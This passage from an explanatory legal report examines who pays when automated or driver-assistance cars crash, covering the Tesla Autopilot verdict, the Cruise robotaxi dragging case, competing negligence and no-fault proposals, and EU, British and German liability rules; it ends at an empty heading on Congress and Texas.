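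Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims before trial and let the design defect and failure-to-warn claims go to the jury. The misrepresentation claim failed because there was no evidence that the victims themselves had relied on anything Tesla said about its cars. The failure-to-warn claim survived even though McGee had never read the manual, which normally defeats such a claim in Florida. The manual was on the car's touchscreen, and an expert for the plaintiffs said it was hard to access there. Bloom decided that jurors could consider whether McGee hadn't read it because of where Tesla had put it.

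### What the jury awarded

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Of this, $59 million was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla had to pay its share:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

McGee's share came to about $86 million, which Tesla did not have to cover. He had settled separately with the plaintiffs. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. That brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, which newspapers rounded to $243 million.

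More than four-fifths of the award was therefore punitive damages. Without them, Tesla would have owed less than the plaintiffs' $60 million settlement offer, which Fortune (2025) reported Tesla had refused.

To win punitive damages under Florida law, the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than more likely than not, that Tesla had shown a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom let the jury decide this because Tesla had received the NTSB's recommendation and had the technology to restrict Autopilot by location but hadn't used it.

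The party with the smaller share of the fault can still owe punitive damages, because these depend on how badly the defendant behaved, not on how the victims' losses are divided. A company could contribute only modestly to a particular death and still have acted recklessly towards thousands of people.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and in February 2026 she refused. She said the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Stempel in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

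Tesla (2025) had argued in its motion to Bloom that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 would have prevented it. More than 70 models offered driver assistance that year, and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by location. Tesla called that car a poor comparison because Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla said that automatic brakes were designed to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for things that weren't there. The Model S had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which the software collects data for future features but can't brake or steer.

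The plaintiffs had answered several of these points before the trial. They argued that McGee's carelessness was a foreseeable result of a design that encouraged people to stop paying attention. They cited Cadillac's system as evidence that a carmaker could limit which roads its system worked on, and doubted that the NTSB would have recommended something impossible. They also said they weren't demanding a perfect car, and that Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly one".

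Tesla's claim that no other car could have stopped is a good answer to the complaint about braking, particularly as McGee had his foot on the accelerator, but it doesn't address the other two complaints. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, or had locked McGee out for a week after his earlier strikeouts, as one of the plaintiffs' experts proposed, he would have had to steer for himself and might not have reached for the phone on the floor.

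McGee might have run the stop sign even without Autopilot, as other drivers do. Another of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without it. Bloom held that the case could go to trial if the plaintiffs had evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, even if they couldn't rule out with certainty that he would have crashed anyway. The ruling settled only whether a jury could hear the case, and how much the design affected McGee's behavior is still a guess.

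The weakness of the braking complaint may matter on its own, because Tesla argues that it deserves a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence. Tesla also says that Bloom should have excluded evidence about Musk's predictions, other Autopilot crashes and the company's handling of the crash data.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade groups, argues that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected the missing features, and that large verdicts will deter carmakers from adding safety technology. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, challenges only the punitive damages. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another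 Autopilot crash because Tesla's features were "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. Bloom had said that case was different because its record lacked the evidence she had seen of what Tesla knew and what other carmakers could already do.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court refuses, they want punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The two sides in the case agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times compensation, but they disagree about whether that means Tesla's share or the full $129 million (Michigan Public, 2025). If it means the full amount, the cap would be $387 million, too high to reduce the punitive damages.

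| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
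| Tesla not liable | None | None | Nothing |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer, and no decision had been reported by early December.

Tesla settled other Autopilot lawsuits in 2026. A settlement ends a claim without a finding that the car was defective or that a defect caused the crash, and it sets no precedent for later claims. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial, or a strong one to avoid another verdict like the one in *Benavides*, so we can infer little about Autopilot's design from the settlements.

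### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes claims like this one easier to bring. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to cars sold before then.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it is installed in the car or runs on a remote server. A company that develops driving software can therefore be strictly liable for defects in it, as a carmaker is for defects in the car. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

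Responsibility also continues after the car leaves the factory. Under the older approach, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software or updates the manufacturer controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a carmaker sends out an update in 2029 that makes its cars worse at recognising cyclists, it can't escape liability by proving that the software was free of defects in 2027. But a better version released later does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

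Someone who presents a plausible claim can also ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

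A further presumption applies if a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, especially because of its technical complexity. She need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

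The directive would have divided the *Benavides* damages very differently, because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party, such as the driver, also contributed to the harm. If a European court had found a defect and valued the losses at the same $129 million, Tesla would have owed all of it and could then have tried to recover some from McGee. The directive provides for no punitive damages, and European courts generally award much less for pain and suffering than American courts do.

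The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over carelessness in building or using AI. It would have given them similar access to evidence and a presumption about causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still largely governs negligence claims.

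### Proving a defect in learned software

American claimants cannot rely on such presumptions. Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, and *Benavides* took more than four years from first complaint to verdict. A case worth tens of millions of dollars can justify that effort, but if the experts cost a hypothetical $300,000, a pedestrian with a broken leg and $150,000 in losses could not sensibly bring the same claim.

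Even experts may be unable to say which part of the system failed. Cummings thought the Model S had malfunctioned, but couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed on their own. The plaintiffs blamed the complex algorithms connecting the systems.

A claimant who relies on the risk-utility test must also identify a reasonable alternative design. If a fuel tank is badly placed, an engineer can draw a better position. For a trained network, the alternative might be training on more examples of pedestrians at night. But retraining can make the software worse at something else, and the claimant usually has no access to the data or computers needed to check. The manufacturer's next version may handle the same scene correctly, but federal evidence rules generally prevent the claimant from using a later fix to prove that the old design was defective.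 She may use it to show that the fix was feasible if the manufacturer denies this.

The *Benavides* plaintiffs avoided much of this difficulty because two of their three complaints concerned where drivers could use the software and how the car monitored them. Jurors can understand these design choices without knowing how a neural network works, and the plaintiffs could point to a rival's car as an alternative design. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi on a road where it was designed to operate can't make either complaint, so she has to show that something was wrong with the driving itself.

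### When the manufacturer and the developer are different companies

Tesla builds both its cars and its driving software, so in *Benavides* it had no outside developer to blame. Many other companies divide the work. The Tempe test car was a Volvo running Uber's software, and Waymo puts its own system into cars from other manufacturers.

Suppose a developer trains its software with the front camera 1.4 meters above the road. The carmaker then redesigns the windshield and moves the camera ten centimeters lower, and the software starts to misjudge how far away pedestrians are. The developer says the carmaker changed the hardware, and the carmaker says the developer approved the new drawings and should have tested the change. The camera and the software may each work as their makers intended but be dangerous together.

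The contract between the carmaker and the camera supplier may say which of them pays in the end, but the injured pedestrian never signed it and probably can't see it. If each company owes only its own percentage of the damages, as Tesla did in Florida, she has to prove a case against both, and she bears the loss if the one with the larger share is insolvent. The European directive makes the carmaker liable for a defective component and holds each company liable for the full amount when both are responsible. She can then collect from either company, and the two can settle their shares between themselves.

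## The view that the company running the driving system should be judged as a driver

A jury that watches a video of a driverless taxi hitting someone can judge the driving much as it would judge a person's. On this view, if a human who drove that way would have been negligent, the company running the driving system should usually have to pay, without the victim having to find out what was wrong with the software.

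Philip Koopman developed this proposal with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) urge legislatures to create a legal category of "computer driver". This would let a victim sue the manufacturer for negligence when its driving system drove carelessly, filling the gap left by vicarious liability, which probably doesn't cover software. The program would not become a legal person or pay anything itself.

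*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) offers a draft statute that compares the car with an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparative fault would still apply, as it does after any other crash.

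The draft also covers the driver who takes the wheel a second before a crash, and it would bar courts from finding him at fault for part of the handover. A person supervising the car could still share the blame, but Koopman would make this depend on effective driver monitoring and on whether the person could reasonably have known that he needed to step in. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman want clear rules for shared control so that companies can't use its complexity to avoid paying.

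### Running a red light

Suppose a driverless taxi enters a junction two seconds after the light turns red and hits a pedestrian on a marked crosswalk, breaking her leg. Her losses are $150,000.

If a human had been driving, the injured woman would have a simple case. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse has automatically breached his duty of care. She would need to prove that the light was red, that the car went through it and that this caused her injury. A video and the traffic light's timing records might be enough. Under a computer-driver law, she could win against the company with the same evidence.

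To bring a design defect claim over the same crash, she would have to explain why the car ran the light. The software may have read the signal for the wrong lane, or its map may have put the signal in the wrong place. An expert would have to work out which happened and then propose a reasonable alternative design. That work could easily cost more than the $150,000 she lost.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that fault-based law is cheaper and more efficient than product liability for everyday crashes, though they would keep product liability as an option. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that product liability should be a last resort.

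The red-light example favours this view because the traffic rule is clear. If a pedestrian steps out between two street lamps, the two sides will argue about when a careful driver would have seen her, and they may need experts and a model of a competent driver to settle it. The pedestrian would save less money than the red-light victim, but she still wouldn't need to examine the code.

### The reasonable computer

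The law professor Ryan Abbott also wants courts to judge what the machine did instead of how engineers designed it, but he aims to encourage automation. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he points out that a human driver is liable only for carelessness, while the supplier of a machine that does the same job can be strictly liable for a defect. The law therefore favours human drivers even where machines are safer. Abbott would let a supplier escape strict liability for driving errors by proving that its system is more likely than not safer on average than a person. Courts would then ask only whether the machine's act was negligent. The supplier would remain strictly liable for a bad engine or brakes.

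Abbott supports this with a hypothetical example in which a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, the human causes 100 deaths and the computer causes 10, for a total of 110. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind reduces it to 20. Abbott would therefore accept a weaker incentive to improve the computers if that put more of them on the road.

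This argument depends on machines being safer than human drivers and on strict liability holding them back. Abbott cites a statistic that 94% of crashes involve human error, but Koopman told Congress that this figure doesn't show who was to blame and that computers make mistakes of their own. Waymo has expanded to 14 cities without the change Abbott wants, though it might have expanded faster with less liability.

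The two proposals would give the red-light victim the same result, since the car's driving counts as negligent under both. They differ when a software flaw makes a car brake late, but no later than a careful human would have. Widen and Koopman would still let the victim bring a product liability claim. Abbott's rule would give her nothing if the company had shown that its cars were safer on average.

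Abbott would eventually raise the standard for people too. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a human driver travelling at 40 miles an hour, and the driver can't stop in time. The driver would be liable if a self-driving version of the car would have stopped in 100 feet, even if no human could have done better. Abbott would make an exception where automation was unavailable or too expensive. Computers would have to match other computers, so a court could compare a self-driving Audi with a self-driving Volvo.

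Greenberg Traurig reported in May 2026 that no legislature had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

### Suing a driverless service today

Without such a law, claimants in California have to combine older kinds of claim. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises fellow injury lawyers to plead several at once. He says the negligence claim should concern the people who run the service, who may have sent cars out in unsafe conditions, tested them too little, supervised remote assistance badly or ignored earlier incidents. He would add a product liability claim, although he considers it harder to prove. He recommends defining the product as the driving system, or as its software and sensors, rather than as "the ride", which sounds like a service.

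Cowan's approach avoids some of the technical argument about design, but the red-light victim still has to connect the car's mistake to a decision someone at the company made. Widen and Koopman's approach would remove this requirement.

She may also have to work out which company to sue, since several can share the work of a driverless service.

| Party | Its work | A failure that could make it liable |
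|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes and tests the driving software | Releasing an update without enough testing |
| Operator | Decides where and when the cars run | Sending cars out in fog they can't handle |
| Fleet partner | Cleans, charges and repairs the cars | Returning a car to service with a damaged sensor |
| Remote assistant | Advises a car that gets stuck | Telling a car to move when someone is in front of it |

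Waymo both develops and operates the driving system in most of its service. Under the joint service with Uber in Austin and Atlanta, announced in 2024, Uber took on cleaning, repairs and depot work, while Waymo kept responsibility for testing and operating the driving system. This arrangement divides the work, but the victim of a crash caused by a bad repair could still sue both companies.

Google's self-driving project, Waymo's predecessor, acknowledged some responsibility for a crash in February 2016, when a test car in Mountain View, California, moved around sandbags and hit the side of a bus. Scientific American's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?* called it the project's first crash caused partly by nonhuman error. Google's admission concerned that one crash and doesn't commit Waymo to paying for later crashes. Volvo had gone further in 2015, promising to pay for any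 injuries or damage that its planned fully autonomous system caused.

Companies can also move the cost among themselves by contract. In one of Abbott's examples, a carmaker agrees to cover the losses of its software suppliers and of the ride-hailing company that uses its cars, in return for better licensing and leasing terms. Remote assistants may work for a contractor, and businesses usually don't have to pay for the negligence of independent contractors. A claimant may therefore need to argue that the operator itself trained or supervised the assistants badly.

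### What passengers agree to

A passenger in a driverless taxi is seldom at fault, but she may not be able to take the company to court. Cowan found in March 2026 that Waymo's terms of use required account holders to bring injury claims to private arbitration in the county of their billing address. Passengers injured in an ordinary ride-hailing car have sometimes been able to sue the driver in court while arbitrating against the company, but a Waymo has no driver to sue.

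The terms are also meant to cover guests. If an account holder and her guest are hurt in the same crash, the account holder will probably have to arbitrate, but the guest may be able to sue in court. Cowan thinks the guest's ability to sue depends on factors such as whether she had a chance to read the terms, how often she had ridden as a guest and whether she was a minor. A pedestrian without a Waymo account never accepted the terms and can sue in court.

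Koopman opposes forced arbitration because it can keep safety problems out of public view and reduce what companies expect to pay for injuries. A computer-driver law would not solve this by itself, because a passenger with a strong negligence claim could still have to take it to private arbitration.

### The Cruise crash

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how applying a human standard can lead to different conclusions about different moments of one crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman recommends assuming that both show the company in the best possible light.

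At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane first. During the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane, the robotaxi sped up by about 8 miles an hour because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived.

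She was, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's predictions showed that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide, but its software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

She entered the lane 21.5 feet in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked at once. It didn't send a braking command for about half a second, and it hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. A front wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

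About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was trying to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer after a crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

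Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". That is true only if we hold the car to human reaction times. Exponent thought a reasonable person could not have reacted in the time available, although a machine could have. Koopman puts more weight on the seconds before the impact. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for her safety, and he thinks the robotaxi may have broken this rule by accelerating towards her. A careful driver might also have slowed on seeing a woman stranded in the next lane. A jury could reasonably have found for or against Cruise on the first impact.

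The dragging is much easier to judge, because people can see that it was careless driving without understanding the software. Exponent accepted that an alert human would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The Nissan's driver and the pedestrian both helped cause the first impacts, but neither chose to move the robotaxi after it had stopped.

Remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators never established exactly what the assistants saw, though Koopman reads the evidence as showing they knew about the dragging almost immediately. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander's call alerted the emergency services about two minutes after the crash.

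The pedestrian settled with the company for more than $8 million, according to a May 2024 news report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The settlement doesn't show how a jury would have divided the fault, or how much of her injury came from the dragging.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's conduct over the following weeks involved a different kind of fault. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise's representatives planned to show the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise did discuss the dragging that day with San Francisco's police,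 fire and transport agencies.

NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended around impact. Quinn Emanuel found that managers were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. The firm concluded that the managers had intended to disclose everything, but it didn't interview the regulators who said otherwise.

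California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, after the company had offered $75,000. Cruise also agreed that year to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. Later that year, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

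All three fines were for what Cruise told officials, not for how its car drove. The incomplete reports couldn't have worsened the pedestrian's injuries, so they would not increase her compensation for them. But the reports mattered to everyone else on the road, because hundreds of other cars could have made the same mistake while regulators didn't know everything that had happened. A company could be blameless for a crash and still deserve punishment for lying about it.

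### Traffic notices for companies

California now treats the company somewhat like a driver when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Since July 1, 2026, state law AB 1777 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company that makes the driving technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives making illegal U-turns, blocking junctions and passing a stopped school bus as examples of violations.

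Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave a notice of noncompliance in the car with its registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the driverless permit of a company that fails to do this. It also considers the notices when making permit decisions, so a pattern of violations could be far more serious for a company than a traffic ticket is for a driver.

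AB 1777 shows that a state can hold a company to ordinary traffic rules without deciding whether its software is defective. But it doesn't create the civil claim that Widen and Koopman want. A notice records an alleged violation, and someone hit by the car would still have to prove her case.

The law also requires companies to give emergency workers a way to speak to the car's remote staff, and to move cars out of an area within two minutes when officials ask. After the Cruise crash, rescuers had to use the car's communication link to ask that it stay still while they freed the pedestrian.

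### Objections to a human standard for software

Civil negligence already depends mostly on conduct, which weakens the critics' argument that software can't be careless because it has no state of mind. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man of limited intelligence to the standard of ordinary prudence. Abbott also cites an American court that found a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for hitting a boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes a 1984 report by the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, which found that fault had already lost much of its original meaning in motor accident cases.

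This reply works for damages but not for crimes that require recklessness or intent, because a prosecutor would still need to find a person, or a company acting through people, with that state of mind.

Another objection is that a software error, unlike a human driver's mistake, can repeat across a fleet. Waymo was providing about 1.5 million rides a month in California in September 2026. At that volume, an error that occurred once in 100,000 rides would happen about 15 times a month. A negligence case about one of those rides might lead to a modest payment and leave the software unchanged.

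However, the company would face a claim each time the error hurt someone, and after the first few claims it could hardly deny knowing about the problem. Later claimants could also argue that its managers were negligent in not fixing it. Regulators can also order a recall. These replies are weaker for a rare error that kills many people at once, such as a bad update that reaches every car overnight. Koopman and Widen themselves warn about such failures, and a rule for judging individual acts of driving probably won't prevent them.

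A human standard may also be too low for a machine. The Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian after the Nissan threw her into its lane, even though a person probably couldn't have. If courts excuse every crash that a human couldn't have prevented, companies have less reason to use the faster reactions they advertise. Widen and Koopman respond that the human standard is a minimum, and that victims can still bring a product liability claim when a machine should have done better. Abbott would compare machines with other machines once they are safe and common enough.

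The same standard may seem too high in odd cases. Driverless cars have run over fire hoses and dragged fallen power lines down the street, mistakes that few people would make. A company might have to pay for such mistakes even if its cars prevented a much larger number of ordinary crashes. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that is safer overall but worse at avoiding white cars. He would still judge it by negligence, and he expects companies to lose many cases where their machines do worse than people.

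Koopman and Widen agree that a good record shouldn't excuse a careless act. Forty years of safe driving don't excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light. A company whose cars crash less often already benefits from facing fewer claims, and it would be strange to reward it again by leaving the people its cars do hit without compensation.

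## The view that victims should be paid without proving fault

Even if courts judged driverless cars as they judge human drivers, the pedestrian hit on the dark road would have to show that the car drove badly. Supporters of no-fault compensation would drop that requirement and pay her because an automated car injured her, whether or not anyone was careless. Their proposal goes further than strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect.

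A victim would be paid sooner under a no-fault scheme, because she wouldn't have to prove what the manufacturer should have designed differently or what the driver would have done without the automation. The *Benavides* jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash in Key Largo.

Claims would also cost less to bring, because a victim could rely on a police report and her medical bills instead of paying experts to find a flaw in the driving software.

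The other main argument concerns safety. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When a car drives itself, that is usually the company behind the software. Suppose a company's cars injure 200 people a year, with average losses of $100,000. A better sensor would cost the company $3 million a year and prevent 40 of the injuries, saving $4 million in losses. If only one victim in four can prove fault, the sensor saves the company $1 million, so the company has a financial reason to leave it out. If the company has to pay every victim, whether or not they can prove that the old sensor was defective, it saves the full $4 million and fits the better one.

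### Who would pay

Some places pay crash victims without requiring proof of fault. In New Zealand, a public fund has covered almost all accidental injuries since 1974, and victims generally can't sue for compensation. About a dozen American states have a narrower version for car crashes. People there claim medical costs from their own insurer up to a limit, and can usually sue only over more serious injuries. These schemes pay quickly, but they do little to make a software company pay more when its cars crash more often.

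In 2019, the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a scheme called "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". Companies that make highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund, which would compensate people injured in crashes arising from the operation of those vehicles. Victims would claim from the fund instead of suing, much as injured workers claim workers' compensation instead of suing their employers. The scheme would begin only once these vehicles made up about a quarter of those on the road. Its effect on safety would depend on how the fund set each company's contribution. If the fund charged by the number of cars sold, careful companies would subsidise careless ones.

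Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, would make manufacturers strictly liable but have them pay the state. In a collision between two driverless cars from different manufacturers, the people in each car might suffer $100,000 in losses. If each manufacturer compensates the people in the other car, each pays $100,000, although better braking by either car could have prevented the whole $200,000 loss. A manufacturer that could have avoided the crash for $150,000 would have had no financial reason to do so. Shavell would therefore charge each manufacturer the full $200,000. The payments would total twice the harm, so giving them to the victims would leave people better off for having crashed. Victims would rely on their own insurance instead.

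In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2020) describe Shavell's proposal as effectively a tax on accidents, meant for a time when automated cars have replaced human drivers. The proposal would give manufacturers strong incentives, but it wouldn't get money to an uninsured pedestrian any faster.

A simpler proposal requires no fund or new tax. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a 2026 newsletter article, urges states to refuse an operating permit to any company that won't accept 100% of the liability for incidents that happen while its automated driving system is in control. The injured person would deal with one company, which could later recover money from its suppliers. The article argues that a company that trusts its system should be willing to accept this liability, so regulators can use that willingness as a test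 without understanding the engineering. It says Waymo already accepts liability for its system.

A start-up with $5 million in the bank can easily pass this test by promising to pay for everything, because it will go bankrupt before it pays more than $5 million. The promise means little unless the permit also requires enough insurance. The proposal also leaves open what counts as an incident. Read literally, the rule would make a taxi company pay a drunk driver who hits its driverless taxi while it is stopped at a red light. The rule also wouldn't have helped the victims in *Benavides*, even though the article opens with that case, because Autopilot is driver assistance and McGee was still the driver.

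### Britain's scheme

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets out who pays after a crash, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out which cars may drive themselves and who is responsible for how they drive. Suppose an authorised car is driving itself when it hits the pedestrian, whose losses come to £500,000.

1. She claims from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
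2. The insurer can reduce the payment if she was partly to blame. If her share is 20%, it pays her £400,000.
3. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable, such as the manufacturer or another driver. At this stage it has to prove negligence or a defect in the usual way.

The person in the driving seat can also claim if he is hurt, whereas ordinary liability insurance doesn't cover a driver's own injuries when he crashes his car. He gets nothing if the accident happened entirely because he carelessly let the car drive itself when he shouldn't have. His policy can also exclude his injuries if he made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update that he should have known was critical to safety. In those cases the insurer would still have to pay the pedestrian, but it could then try to recover the money from the person in the driving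 seat.

Under this scheme, the insurer and the manufacturer can still argue about whether the car was defective, but the pedestrian no longer has to wait for the outcome. An insurer is also better placed than the pedestrian to prove a defect. It wouldn't spend £300,000 on experts to recover £150,000, but if it had paid 50 claims involving the same software, the same experts could help it recover millions. If it doesn't pursue the manufacturer, it bears the cost and passes it on to car owners through their premiums. The manufacturer would be affected only indirectly, when its cars became more expensive to insure.

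The 2024 Act deals mainly with safety regulation and criminal responsibility. It calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and protects him from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, so he commits no offence if it runs a red light. He still has to make sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts, and he can lose his immunity if he doesn't take over in time when the car signals him to. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee it.

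Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer. This company must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally, judged against the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, can be a crime, with heavier penalties when someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A payment scheme needs rules like these because an insurer that settles quickly may never find out what went wrong.

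The insurance rules took effect in April 2021. The 2024 Act became law on May 20, 2024. The government at the time intended it to operate from 2026, but the next government postponed it to the second half of 2027. The new government also planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under separate permits. Until the Act's main provisions take effect, nobody in the driving seat in Britain has the new immunity.

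### Germany's scheme

Germany has held the keepers of cars strictly liable since 1909, so it didn't need a new kind of liability for automated cars. The keeper is the person or company that runs the car for its own use, usually the owner. For a driverless taxi, it would be the operator. If the car injures someone while in operation, the keeper has to pay, whether a person or a computer was driving. The keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster, so an ordinary software fault wouldn't count.

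In practice the pedestrian would claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which every car must have. Her own carelessness would reduce her payment, as in Britain, and the insurer could try to recover its money from the manufacturer. The British scheme covers only authorised self-driving cars, so a victim there may have to prove that the automation was on. A German victim can claim after being hit by any ordinary car, including one with driver assistance, and doesn't need the car's data to establish whether the automation was on. But the keeper's liability generally doesn't cover people who were operating the car themselves.

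The law limits what the keeper owes under this rule. The limits per accident are €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for damage to property. Both double if the use of an automated driving system caused the harm. If a driverless van injured a group of pedestrians whose losses totaled €14 million, they would share €10 million, or about 71% of what each lost. To get the rest, they would have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective, so the most badly injured victims may still need a long trial.

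A law passed in 2021 allows driverless cars in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" oversees them. The supervisor, usually in a control room, can switch the system off and approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously, as Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to in the Uber test car. A supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre can be personally liable, and the keeper's insurance has to cover the supervisor as well.

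| Scheme | Who pays first | Who receives the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and Rabin | A fund financed by manufacturers | Injured people | Proposed in 2019 |
| Shavell | Each manufacturer involved | The state | Proposed in 2019 |
| Permit condition | The company holding the permit | Injured people | Proposed in 2026 |
| Britain | The car's insurer | Injured people, including the user-in-charge | Insurance rules in force, most of the 2024 Act due in 2027 |
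| Germany | The keeper's insurer | Injured people other than those operating the car | In force |

### Congress and Texas

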